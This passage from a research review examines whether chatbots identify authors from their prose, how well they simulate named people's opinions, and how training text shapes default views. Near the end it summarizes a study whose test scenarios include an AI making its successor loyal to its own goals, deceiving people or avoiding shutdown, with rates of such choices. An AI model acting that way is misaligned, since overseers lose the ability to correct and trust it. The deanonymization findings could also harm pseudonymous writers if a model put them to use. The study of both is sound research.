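| Language research papers | 120 | 46% | 35% | 23% | 32% |
| Stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32% | 20% | 23% | 19% |

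The score for journal reviews is low partly because a detector classed about half of them as written by AI. Among the rest, Fable named 39% of the reviewers. For papers, naming any co-author counted as correct, but for Reddit the model had to give the exact username.

So Piper's results were not a fluke, but they were not typical. Fable was right about only 27% of the texts in the four public collections. Its stated confidence helps to separate good guesses from bad ones. It gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of these were right, which means that only about 7% of the others were. Only 0.3% of its answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more, compared with 3.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. Fable must therefore rarely attribute obscure people's writing to famous authors with high confidence, although Opus 4.7, the model Piper tested, may have done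 so more often.

An author who tests a model on her own writing should also repeat the question. The researchers asked Fable about each Reddit comment five times. It gave the same answer every time for about a third of the comments, and roughly three-quarters of those answers were right.

### Exposure and recognition

Fable identified 2% of comments by Reddit users who had posted nothing in the same community over the previous year, 13% for those with 1 to 50 posts, and 69% for those with more than 500. In fiction, it identified 4% of stories by authors without a Goodreads profile, half of those by authors with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings, and all 34 by authors with more than 10,000.

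These are correlations, and exposure isn't the only difference between the groups. When someone posts 500 times in a small community about a programming language, there are fewer other plausible authors than when someone posts about politics. Fable correctly identified who wrote 79% of the comments in a C++ community but only 13% in one for anthropology questions.

For the ICML reviewers, Desai and colleagues counted how often each reviewer's name appeared near the name of a leading machine learning conference in Dolma, an open training corpus. This count had a rank correlation of 0.31 with how often Fable recognized the reviewer's work, compared with 0.13 for the reviewer's number of papers and 0.11 for citations. The true relationship may well be stronger, because Dolma is only a stand-in for Anthropic's undisclosed corpus and name counts are a crude measure of how much someone has written.

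A simpler measure worked better. The researchers asked each model to rate how familiar it was with a named person, from 0 to 3. Fable identified who wrote 76% of the reviews by people it had rated 3, and none of the reviews by people it had rated 0.

The models could also imitate some of the people they recognized. Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts, given only the username and the community, and then tried to name the account that each comment imitated. It succeeded with at least one of the two comments for 45% of the accounts that it had both rated as familiar and recognized from real comments. It never succeeded for accounts that it had neither rated as familiar nor recognized.

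This study comes close to making the comparison that the other imitation studies lack, because the accounts ranged from familiar to unknown and the prompts included no writing samples. It suggests that a model can learn enough about a familiar writer in training to produce recognizable imitations. But Opus 5.5 judged its own imitations and may have relied on the same few habits or favourite subjects it had put in, so a human reader might not recognize the person at all.

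### Style or subject

A model can often guess an author from the subject alone. If somebody writes 800 words on the history of parking meters in Leeds, there may be only three plausible authors. Desai and colleagues tested this with 34 human-written research papers. When Opus 5.5 saw only five keywords and had to name two people who worked on the subject, it named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% with the full text. The subject helped much less with journal reviews. Opus named the reviewer 2% of the time from the reviewed paper's title and abstract, and 28% of the time from the full review.

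However, the full text contains arguments, favourite examples and citations as well as style. Reviewers often cite their own papers, and Fable named 80% of those who did but only 17% of those who didn't. Even for reviewers who didn't cite themselves, Fable could draw on their opinions about the research as well as their style.

To reduce the role of style, the researchers had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite the texts to disguise the author while keeping the content. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 41% to about 16% on the volunteers' reviews and from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments, so wording evidently contributed a good deal. But for 34 stories by authors whom Opus rated very familiar, it named the right author for 32 before the rewriting and about 28 afterwards. Disguising a famous novelist's prose would probably not hide her identity, because her plots and themes would remain.

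Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, separated style from subject in a different way. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, each on about 640,000 tokens by one of eight novelists, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. They then measured how well each model predicted books held out of training. The model trained on a book's own author always predicted it best, so they matched every book to the right author.

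When researchers replaced all the content words with a placeholder and trained new models on what was left, mainly words such as "the" and "of", the models still reliably distinguished five of the eight authors. Models trained on only the content words distinguished six. Words such as "the" and "of" can therefore identify an author to some extent, even without her subject matter. But each model was trained on only one novelist and tested on a whole book. The experiment shows that an author's prose contains an identifying pattern, but it does not show that a chatbot trained on millions of writers has learned that pattern.

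### Tests that supply candidates or search

Other studies of identification give the model outside help, so their success rates don't measure what the model learned about an author in training. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarized each person's posts, removed names and links, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people and named the wrong person in 25 cases.

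It searched for a person's identity using facts such as their career and interests. In their other experiments, the researchers gave models large sets of candidate profiles to search. They note that their methods depend mainly on what people say, not how they say it. The results are worrying for people who post under pseudonyms, but a chatbot answering a question about parking would not normally try to identify who asked it.

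Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, show how much a model's ability to identify an author can depend on the material it is given. They asked an agent built on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, to list 20 possible authors for each of 1,000 news articles. Using web search and the model's own knowledge, the agent listed the true author for 1.2% of articles. When they added a database of journalists' earlier articles, this rose to 78.1%. Even with the database, the agent's first choice was right for only 7.8% of articles.

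Their result without the database, which partly tests the model's own knowledge, was very poor. Desai and colleagues got much better results, but with newer models and other kinds of writing, so we can't tell how well Fable would have done on the same articles. Supplying names helps newer models too. When Fable received the public list of 3,672 ICML reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of the reviews rose from 55% to 76%.

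### Why a model's reasons are poor evidence

The models' guesses usually came with reasons, many of which Piper found absurd. For her review of the film *To Be or Not to Be*, Claude's reason was that effective altruists, a movement of people who try to do the most good they can, famously love the film. For her college essay, ChatGPT's reason was that the writer was clearly someone who would grow up to explain complex policy ideas. Piper thinks the models pick up tiny habits in her prose and make up the reasons afterwards.

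She did not test this opinion, but there is a good argument for it. A model arrives at a name through a very large number of calculations and has no written record of them to consult. When somebody asks why it chose Piper, it produces an explanation that is likely given the passage and the name, as it could for a name somebody else had chosen. Reasons that a model writes before it answers can influence the answer, because they become part of the text it is continuing, but they may still leave out whatever mattered most.

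Desai and colleagues checked thousands of factual claims in the models' explanations of ICML reviews, and web searches supported about 96% of those they could assess. But a claim can be true without being what led the model to its answer. For example, Claude might correctly say that a reviewer uses British spelling but have recognized the reviewer from something else.

Another of their experiments illustrates this, though it concerned whether a human or an AI had written a text. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a human must have written a text because a date in it came before the rise of language models. But the dates made little difference to its answers. When the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents, at most four of Opus's verdicts on who had written the prose changed, no more than when they asked the same question twice.

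Changing the text is a better way to find out what a model relied on than asking it for its reasons. In a small experiment, Järviniemi shortened one of his essays from the end until Claude stopped recognizing him as the author. When he removed a sentence that gave his anxiety about other people's reactions as part of an explanation, Claude's correct answers fell from six out of 12 to none. He takes this as a sign that Claude was using his style, because the sentence said little about his subject.

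### Recognition when nobody asks

Piper concludes that Claude will identify her within a few substantive exchanges. If she is right, turning off memory gives well-known authors less anonymity than they might expect. Memory settings control what a chatbot keeps from their earlier chats, but they don't remove what the model learned about them from its training data. A model that recognized an author's prose could connect an anonymous question about parking with thirty years of her columns and treat her as a known user from the first long message.

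That conclusion needs two further steps, because in all these tests the model was asked outright for a name. The model would have to recognize her while answering a question about parking, and recognizing her would have to change its answer. Piper mentions academics and researchers whom a model identified mid-chat, but she doesn't say what they had asked it.

A model may recognize an author unprompted, since it learns in pretraining to use clues about who wrote a text without being asked to. An experiment on reasoning suggests that this is more likely for famous people. Desai and colleagues varied how much Fable reasoned before naming who wrote Reddit comments. For very familiar accounts, it was right nearly 90% of the time even at the lowest setting. For accounts that were only a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 38% at the highest. So a model seems to need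 little reasoning to recognize a well-known writer, but recognizing a minor one like Stevens may take deliberate reasoning that it has no reason to do when the question is about parking.

Most chat messages also contain less evidence of who wrote them than the test passages did. The Reddit comments were all at least 200 words long, and Fable identified the writer of only 14% of stories under 500 words. When Richard Dawkins opened two new chats to ask Claude about Donald Trump, those chats probably contained very little of his prose. The conversation where he shared his novel contained far more.

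A model may recognize an author without naming them. In a follow-up, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, Stevens reported that Claude Opus 4.8 refused to guess much more often than Opus 4.7 and never named him when it did guess. Commenters disagreed about whether Anthropic had trained the model to hide its ability to identify authors or the ability had gotten worse. One commenter had to persuade Opus 4.8 for four turns before it would guess, and his name was not among its first 20 guesses. On another occasion, it had recognized him from 500 words.

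Desai and colleagues found that Fable gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, but for only 14 through the programmers' interface. It had the same training both times, so most of the extra refusals can't have come from a lack of knowledge. A model that declines to name the essayist might still use what it knows about her in its reply.

To find out, a researcher could paste in 500 unpublished words by the essayist on a subject unrelated to parking, then ask whether the town should charge for parking, without asking who wrote the passage. In other chats, the researcher would ask the same question after a disguised version of the passage or a passage by an unknown writer. In a separate chat, the researcher would ask the model to name the author of each passage. If the answers moved towards the essayist's published position only after passages that the model could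 attribute to her, that would be good evidence that it had recognized her and acted on it. The researcher should also include passages by bloggers whom the model mistakes for her, because it might be giving them the answers it would give her.

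## How well models reproduce a named person's views

A model that recognizes an author and can imitate her prose may still be wrong about her views. To check, researchers have to compare the answers the model gives in her name with her own.

In an early study, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the works of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who wrote about consciousness and free will. They asked Dennett and then the model the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers to each from the model without picking the best ones. Readers tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

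The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out his answers from machine-generated ones 51% of the time, while the researchers had expected 80%. Readers of philosophy blogs did so 48% of the time, and ordinary participants did little better than chance. On two questions, about robots and free will, the experts preferred a machine answer to Dennett's own.

The quiz format favored the model, because each question included four of its answers and only one had to be convincing. An expert who could always rule out three of them, but had to guess between the fourth and Dennett's, would score 50%. The results are therefore consistent with a model whose answers were often unconvincing but occasionally very good.

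Dennett's opinion was similar. He said in Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* that most of the machine's answers were "pretty good", that a few were nonsense or got his views wrong, and that a few of the best contained something he "would sign on to without further ado". His informal verdict is better evidence of accuracy than the quiz scores, because only he could say whether he agreed with an answer.

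GPT-3 is now several generations old. Later researchers have mostly skipped the fine-tuning and simply told a model whom to impersonate.

### More authentic than the real thing

*Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2024) uses 520 answers that 112 panellists gave on *Question Time*, a BBC debate programme. About half the panellists were politicians, and the rest included journalists, business people and writers. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo each question and the first paragraph of the panellist's Wikipedia article, and told it to answer as that person in about 200 words. A representative sample of 948 British adults then rated real and generated answers, believing all of them came from the programme.

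People rated model-generated answers as more authentic than the real answers panellists gave on national television. The gap was 0.66 standard deviations when people saw one answer at a time, and 0.22 when they compared the two side by side. The gap was larger for coherence and relevance, probably because the panellists were speaking under pressure.

Raters scored real answers 0.46 standard deviations lower for authenticity when the researchers attributed them to a randomly chosen panellist than when they used the right name. The raters evidently had some idea of what each panellist would say, and the generated answers matched it.

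But raters judged about half of the generated answers to differ in content from what the panellist had really said, and only about a third to be similar. The answers that differed seemed about as authentic as the similar ones (the correlation between similarity and authenticity was −0.16).

A generated answer can differ from the person's own and still represent their views correctly. A politician asked about housing might discuss planning law one week and rents the next without having changed her mind. To measure accuracy, the researchers would have needed to ask the panellists whether they agreed with the answers generated in their names.

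### Why a convincing answer can be wrong

People judge whether an answer is authentic by comparing it with their image of the person, which comes from the same sort of articles and broadcasts that the model learned from. Suppose an essayist favours parking charges everywhere except at hospitals, but has mentioned the exception only to friends. A model impersonating her would probably argue for hospital charges too, and her readers might find this more like her than her real answer because it fits her reputation.

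*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test in which models imitated a volunteer using ten years of private messages. The imitations failed to fool the volunteer's acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

The AI did better in the researchers' own test. Friends and colleagues of one researcher chatted with the researcher and an AI clone at the same time, and picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. With so few rounds, that is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The conversations were about invented emergencies, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules discouraged personal questions, so the clone could do well without knowing much about the researcher's opinions.

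A simulation can also be convincing in ordinary exchanges but fail when the person would object. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), models produced the next remark by a named US Supreme Court justice during oral argument. When annotators chose the more realistic of two remarks, four of the eight simulators did better than the justices' real remarks, partly because some of the real ones were about procedure, while the models had been told to probe the lawyer's case.

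The researchers then changed the lawyer's last statement so that the lawyer was rude to the court, made political points that conflicted with the justice's known views, or started arguing for the other side. Even the best simulators objected to the rudeness less than 40% of the time, and no simulator objected to the other provocations as often as 10% of the time. There are no real responses to compare these with, but it is hard to believe that the justices would have objected so rarely.

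Newer models also reproduce a person's reactions less accurately than the facts about them. In *From Memory to Behavior* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, replied to followers' comments as a real social media influencer. With simple prompting, the models averaged 96 out of 100 for factual consistency but 71 for reacting as the influencer would. The second score rose to 78 when the prompt included descriptions of how the influencer had handled similar comments. An AI judge gave these scores and agreed only moderately with human judges. The factual score is also inflated, because short replies contain few facts to get wrong.

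### Predicting real votes

Politicians' votes are a much firmer test because they are on record, so nobody has to judge whether a model's answer sounds right. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) tried to predict 27,770 votes by 710 members of the European Parliament on 47 proposals. They used Llama and Qwen models, and chose Llama because its training data ended before the first of these votes took place in January 2024.

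For each vote, the model received speeches from the debate, with names and parties removed, and instructions to vote as a particular member. The main prompt gave the member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European political group.

About 77% of the real votes were in favour, so a model could look accurate by always predicting yes. The researchers therefore used a weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed votes and false predictions for each option. Always predicting yes scores 0.666, while the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.793.

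They also varied what a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, knew about the member.

| Prediction method | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Always predict a vote in favour | 0.666 |
| Model given the name only | 0.681 |
| Model given the name and European group | 0.718 |
| Model given the name and national party | 0.722 |
| Model given the name and all other details | 0.728 |

Giving the model only the name produced about a quarter of the improvement over always predicting yes, and adding the national party raised that to about 90%. So most of the model's success came from knowing how a party's members tend to vote, and little from what it had learned about the individual.

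That result is discouraging for the idea that models learn about public figures from their training data, but it comes from a small, old model. When given only a name, the model mentioned the right European group at least once for just 150 of 653 members. Claude Fable 5.2 can name some obscure academics from their anonymous reviews, so it could probably identify many more of these politicians. We can't tell from this whether it would also predict their votes better than their party labels do.

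### Does fame help?

No published study appears to test directly whether models are more accurate about the views of more famous people. The closest evidence concerns facts. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted entities into three groups by how many statements Wikidata contained about them. GPT-5.4's recall, the share of known facts it produced, rose from 24% for the least documented group to 39% for the most documented. Its precision, the share of its statements that were correct, rose much less, from 76% to 79%.

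GPT-5.4 made more statements about well-documented entities than about obscure ones, but they were only slightly more reliable. An opinion test, by contrast, requires an answer to every question. A model with little information about a politician can guess her views from her party, and an observer may not notice.

A famous person's opinion on a given topic may also be missing from the training data. A novelist with millions of readers might never have written about parking, while a little-known transport economist might have published a detailed position on it. A model could easily simulate the economist's views on parking better than the novelist's.

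### People described by a profile

Researchers have tested models much more on ordinary people than on public figures, usually describing each person with a list of characteristics. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1*, Li and Yao (2026) gave the model details such as income, education and race for 2,882 Americans and asked how each had voted in 2024. GPT-4.1 was right 61% of the time, compared with 65% for logistic regression, a standard statistical method, using the same information. Guessing that everyone had voted for Kamala Harris would have been right 53% of the time.

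GPT-4.1 predicted 100 people's views on whether modern medical treatments are worth their cost more accurately when their profiles also included their health habits and beliefs. Its accuracy rose from 59% to 75% on this question, which divides Americans almost evenly. Published columns might similarly help a model predict an essayist's opinions, but only on subjects related to what she has written.

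Even a long questionnaire may capture little of what makes someone different from other people. Wellyanto and colleagues cite 19 studies that built "digital twins" of ordinary people from more than 500 of each person's answers. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' responses had an average correlation of 0.20 with the real person's, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation (0.20 squared).

Kreutner and colleagues cite a more encouraging study, in which models that had read long interviews with people reproduced their survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Interviews may be more informative than questionnaires. But a model can also score high accuracy by giving answers that most people share. About 90% of Americans in Li and Yao's data thought the benefits of childhood vaccines outweighed the risks, so a model that ignored the profiles and always gave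 that answer would be right about 90% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 89% with the shorter profiles.

Politicians are unusually predictable because they vote with their parties, so the European Parliament results don't show that named people are easier to simulate than ordinary people. A fair comparison would require asking the model the same questions about both groups and checking whether it did better than a rule that gives everyone their camp's usual answer.

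*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested how well fine-tuned models predict ordinary people's choices about proposals from the programmes of the Brazilian politicians Lula and Bolsonaro. The models did better than a rule based only on participants' political camp in 21 of 24 cases. So models can learn more about people than which side they are on, at least with suitable training.

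### Playing a person or describing one

A model may respond differently when asked to answer as the essayist than when asked what the essayist would probably say. The results may also depend on whether the model has had post-training.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 survey questions about economics. In one test, a model repeatedly answered as a member of a group, such as Republicans or Protestants, and the researchers tallied its answers. In the other, the model directly estimated what percentage of the group would choose each option.

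The base models simulated group members better than the post-trained models did. For the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, about 27% of the base version's simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution, compared with 43% for the post-trained version. Post-training generally improved direct estimates, lowering the same model's error from 22% to 19%. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on estimates, had the lowest error, at 14%.

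The base models had an advantage partly because their answers varied, as people's do. On this measure they were often no better than assuming every option was equally popular, though they did better on another measure that gave credit for near misses. They also shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size. The post-trained models roughly doubled those differences, so the Democrats and Republicans they simulated were much further apart than real ones.

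Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model asked to answer as a Republican plays a character, the Assistant, who is in turn playing a Republican. The Assistant repeatedly gives the answer it predicts a typical Republican would give. When it makes an estimate instead, it can draw on its knowledge without playing a second character.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested GPT-4o-mini on 84 questions about American politics. When the model was prompted to answer as individual people, its answers were far too uniform. Asking it for the whole distribution of answers instead matched real opinion more closely in 77% of cases.

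Both studies concern groups, so applying them to a named person takes some guesswork. They suggest that an author who wants to know what a chatbot has learned about her should refer to herself by name, in the third person, and ask how likely that person is to hold each of several positions. If she asks the chatbot to speak as her, it may play up her best-known opinions.

### What a model is likely to get wrong about a public figure

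Several of these studies found that models caricature the people they simulate. GPT-4.1 predicted that 98% of simulated Californians would vote for Harris, when 59% of real voters did. The simulated justices asked mostly one or two types of question and made almost none of the jokes that real justices make. A simulation of an essayist known for writing about land and rent might similarly bring every subject back to them, even if the real essayist had been trying for years to write about other things.

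Models can also replace a person's opinion with the average opinion of their political camp. For a conservative who supports open borders, this would give the wrong view on immigration. In the European Parliament study, simulated members of the same party disagreed with each other slightly less than real members do. The models also did worst on groups at the political edges, whose simulated members were more likely to change their votes when the researchers reversed the arguments in the speeches. Models may therefore simulate a centre-left author better than an equally famous nationalist or communist.

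Models may also give outdated positions, because they learn from a person's old writing as well as the new. Suppose an essayist defended parking charges in 1,500 columns, then changed her mind and argued against the charges in 15. If a model counted every column equally, her current view would get only about 1% of the weight. A model that took dates into account would do better. A famous change of mind might also generate enough news coverage to correct the model's answer, but a quiet one probably wouldn't. A model can't reflect a change made after its training ended unless it searches the web.

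These errors are hard to spot because models give plausible reasons for them. Kreutner and colleagues saw explanations that drew on real details of a politician's life but defended a vote the politician had not cast.

A model will probably reproduce a public figure's published positions fairly well, especially ones she has repeated, but be much less reliable about opinions she has changed or never published. For example, if it correctly states her view on street parking, it may only be repeating what she wrote. Correctly predicting that she would make an exception for hospitals would be better evidence that it can infer her views, provided she had never published that exception and most of her allies disagreed with it.

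Even then, the model would only have shown that it could predict her view. When Kreutner and colleagues removed the politicians' identities and told Llama 3.1 70B to be a helpful assistant, it voted for 43 of the 47 proposals, including many it had voted against while playing far-right politicians.

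## Does more text for a view change what a model says by default?

If a chatbot favours parking charges by default, the cause could be the essayist's columns, other people's writing or the examples the developer chose for post-training.

Comparing a model's answers with its training text can't separate these causes. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open models and used other language models to label each document's politics. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets, by between 1.7 to 1 and 6.3 to 1. The researchers then gave the models 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, each in 72 versions. Across eight policy issues, such as welfare and migration, the models' positions correlated with those in their training data at 0.88 on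 average.

Each of those correlations is based on only eight data points. The pretraining datasets were also very similar (average correlation 0.96), so a model's answers would probably match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association, not a cause.

An author's influence is even harder to isolate this way, because the training data also contains the writing of people who agree with her. To show that her text made a difference, researchers would have to train a second model without it, keep everything else the same, and compare the answers. Nobody outside the companies can do this with a commercial chatbot, but researchers have run similar experiments on smaller models.

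### Adding text about how AIs behave

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what its training text contains about AI. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers filtered out documents about AI, about 9% of the main corpus, and replaced them with other text. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus synthetic articles, papers and stories, which made up about 1% of their training. In high-stakes situations, the AIs in these documents behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

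The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The second choice counts as misaligned, as do answers that involve deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions but not the other 1,503. On average, each covered question had about 2,800 documents in each direction.

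All four models then went through the same post-training, first on about two million example conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. For the last column, the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Training text | Base model, covered questions | Base model, other questions | After post-training, covered questions |
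|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The favourable documents had a large effect that survived post-training. The gap between the first and last models was slightly smaller (35% against 13%) without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The improvement on questions the documents did not cover also shows that the base model had learned more than answers to particular scenarios.

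The unfavourable documents made the base model slightly worse on the covered questions, but after post-training it behaved better than the model that had never received them. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has learned more about bad behaviour may be easier to train to avoid it. When they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, the harm lasted through post-training, and the finished models chose the misaligned action 42% to 43% of the time. So adding text that describes a behaviour doesn't reliably make the finished assistant more likely to show it.

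Adding the text late in pretraining also reduced the amount needed. When the researchers added 500 million tokens of favourable documents in the last 1% of pretraining, the finished model scored 9%, the same as the model that had received eleven times as much throughout. This fits the *Hubble* finding that models forgot passages they had seen only early in training. An author whose columns appeared late in pretraining might influence the model more than one with the same amount of text near the beginning.

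This is the clearest evidence that pretraining text can change an assistant's defaults, but it is weak evidence about the essayist. The added documents described how AI assistants behave, and the test asked the model to act as one, whereas her columns are about parking. The researchers also added about 800 times as many tokens as she has written in her life, and their corpus was about 1/27 the size of the one assumed in the earlier calculation of her share.

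Fiction had much less effect. The researchers added classic novels rewritten to include kind AI characters, among them a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. Gwern's suspicion that models keep fiction separate from fact would explain the weak result. Tice and colleagues instead suggest that the effect was weak because stories are mostly plot and scenery, and these ones did not resemble the test.

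Each mix of text had only one training run, and the models were far smaller than commercial ones. Companies also use much more elaborate post-training, which could weaken the effect.

### Mixing two groups' opinions

An experiment on opinions comes closer to the parking question. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) selected American survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers, and did the same for pairs of groups defined by education and religion. They paraphrased half of the questions and attached one group's majority answer to each paraphrase. Across eleven training sets, one group's share of these answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, with the other group's answers making up the rest.

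The researchers used these sets to train base versions of Llama, Qwen and OLMo with seven or eight billion parameters. They compared five training paths built from three methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to copy example answers, DPO teaches it to prefer one answer to another, and GRPO rewards it for answers it generates itself. Every path began with supervised fine-tuning. One stopped there, and the others continued with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. Only the last stage of each path used the uneven mixture.

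Two scores describe the results. The agreement score is the number of answers that match the first group's majority, divided by the number that match either group's. The amplification score measures how far the model's lean exceeds the lean in its training data.

Suppose Democrats supply 70% of the training answers. The finished model answers 100 questions and matches the Democratic majority on 81, the Republican majority on 9 and neither on 10. Its agreement score is 81 ÷ (81 + 9) = 0.90, and its amplification score is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points. An agreement score of 0.60 would give an amplification score of −10 points, meaning that the model still leaned Democratic, but less than its training data did. If Democrats supplied less than half of the answers, the amplification score would instead be their share of the answers minus the agreement score.

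Averaging the results over the three models and three pairs of groups gives these amplification scores, in percentage points.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | +15 | −5 |
| Then DPO | +17 | −7 |
| Then GRPO | +9 | −8 |
| Then DPO and GRPO | +4 | −10 |
| Then GRPO and DPO | +13 | −9 |

On questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the imbalance between the groups. On other questions, their answers still moved towards the group with more training examples, but less than proportionally, and the effect levelled off once either group supplied more than about 70% of the training answers.

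Some of the amplification comes from counting only a model's most probable answer. A model that gives the Democratic answer a 60% probability on every question will choose it every time. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, amplification was smaller but did not disappear.

Written reasoning also reduced the excess agreement. In another version of the experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote reasoning to support the supervised and DPO training answers, and the models reasoned before answering. Their agreement scores then roughly followed the mixture instead of exceeding it, so the models still learned a group's opinions. Because the training text had also changed, it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the models reasoning before they answered.

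Liu and colleagues altered post-training data, not pretraining data. For the questions on party, each training set contained only 2,500 examples, all about opinions. Amplification persisted when the researchers mixed in general tasks, but even that mixture differed greatly from a web corpus, where a columnist's work is a tiny fraction of the text. The experiment is better evidence for the rival explanation that defaults come from post-training. It shows how a modest imbalance in a developer's examples could become a larger one in the assistant.

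If pretraining amplified opinions in the same way, the essayist would benefit only where her side was already ahead. If 30% of the relevant text favoured parking charges, the model might favour them less than 30% of the time, even if she had written most of that 30%. She would be most likely to change the model's answer where opinion in the corpus was almost evenly divided.

Opinions can also pass from one model to another through text that doesn't state them. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite leanings answer questions on mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, then trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination they tested, the smaller models picked up some of the difference in opinion. A developer that trains a model on a competing model's output could therefore give it some of the same political leanings. If three chatbots agree with an author, she can't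 assume that they acquired the view independently.

### Whose opinions the defaults resemble

The questions in that experiment came from a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, which compared early models' answers with surveys of Americans. Base models' answers tended to be closest to those of moderates and people with lower incomes. The answers of OpenAI's models trained with human feedback were closer to those of liberal, well-educated and richer people. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) notes that Americans aged 65 and over were among the groups whose opinions models reflected least well.

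More recent work on open models also finds a lean to the left, but it begins earlier in training. The models that Ceron and colleagues tested generally favoured a larger welfare state, environmental protection and a liberal society, and opposed free-market economic policy and stricter migration rules. OLMo 3 leaned the same way before and after post-training, although the base version answered less consistently. Post-training may have strengthened this lean. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about six to one in OLMo's supervised fine-tuning data, compared with less than two to one in its pretraining data.

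*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found that models' answers about US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights, matched the views in their pretraining text but did not strongly match surveyed opinion. A survey counts each person once, whereas a corpus gives more weight to people who write a lot and whose work others copy. The corpus therefore overrepresents the essayist, but also the journalists, academics and campaigners she spends her time with.

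Default answers also vary with where a model comes from. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compared how models rated political figures and found that the differences between regions generally matched the differences between languages. For example, a model that supports only Russian and English may reflect Russian texts more strongly than one that supports many languages. But a developer's region also affects the rules it applies to the model's answers, and the researchers could not separate the effect of those rules from the effect of the training text.

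This evidence supports the shared-milieu explanation at least as well as it supports the influence of any author. Suppose the chatbot and the essayist each take her milieu's usual side on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and their departures from it are unrelated. They will both take the usual side on 64% of questions and both depart from it on 4%, so they will agree on 68%. An author who takes that side only 20% of the time will agree with the same chatbot on 32%. The essayist could easily conclude that the chatbot had learned from her, even if its developer had removed all her writing from the training data.

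The questions on which she disagrees with her milieu are much more informative. In this example, the chatbot should take her side on only 20% of them if her writing has had no influence. If she supports parking charges but opposes cycle lanes, and the chatbot unexpectedly opposes cycle lanes too, their agreement is harder to explain by her milieu. Consistent agreement across many such questions would be good evidence that her writing, or other people's discussion of it, had influenced the chatbot.

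The surveys compare models with groups, not individual authors, so they can't show whether models agree more often with prolific conservatives than with little-known ones who hold the same views.

The two explanations can also overlap. If the essayist persuaded a generation of planners, she helped shape the milieu that the chatbot resembles. Removing only her columns from the corpus would leave that influence in place.

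### One source in different amounts

Tice and colleagues varied the amount of text on a theme, and Liu and colleagues varied the balance between two groups, but neither study varied how much of one author's writing a model was trained on. The closest experiment used text from a government. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) further pretrained Llama 2 13B on up to 64,000 state-scripted Chinese newspaper articles. They then gave the model ordinary English-language post-training and asked it 144 questions about Chinese politics.

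After the model was trained on 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the articles had made no difference. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model said it was, while the model trained on all 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country.

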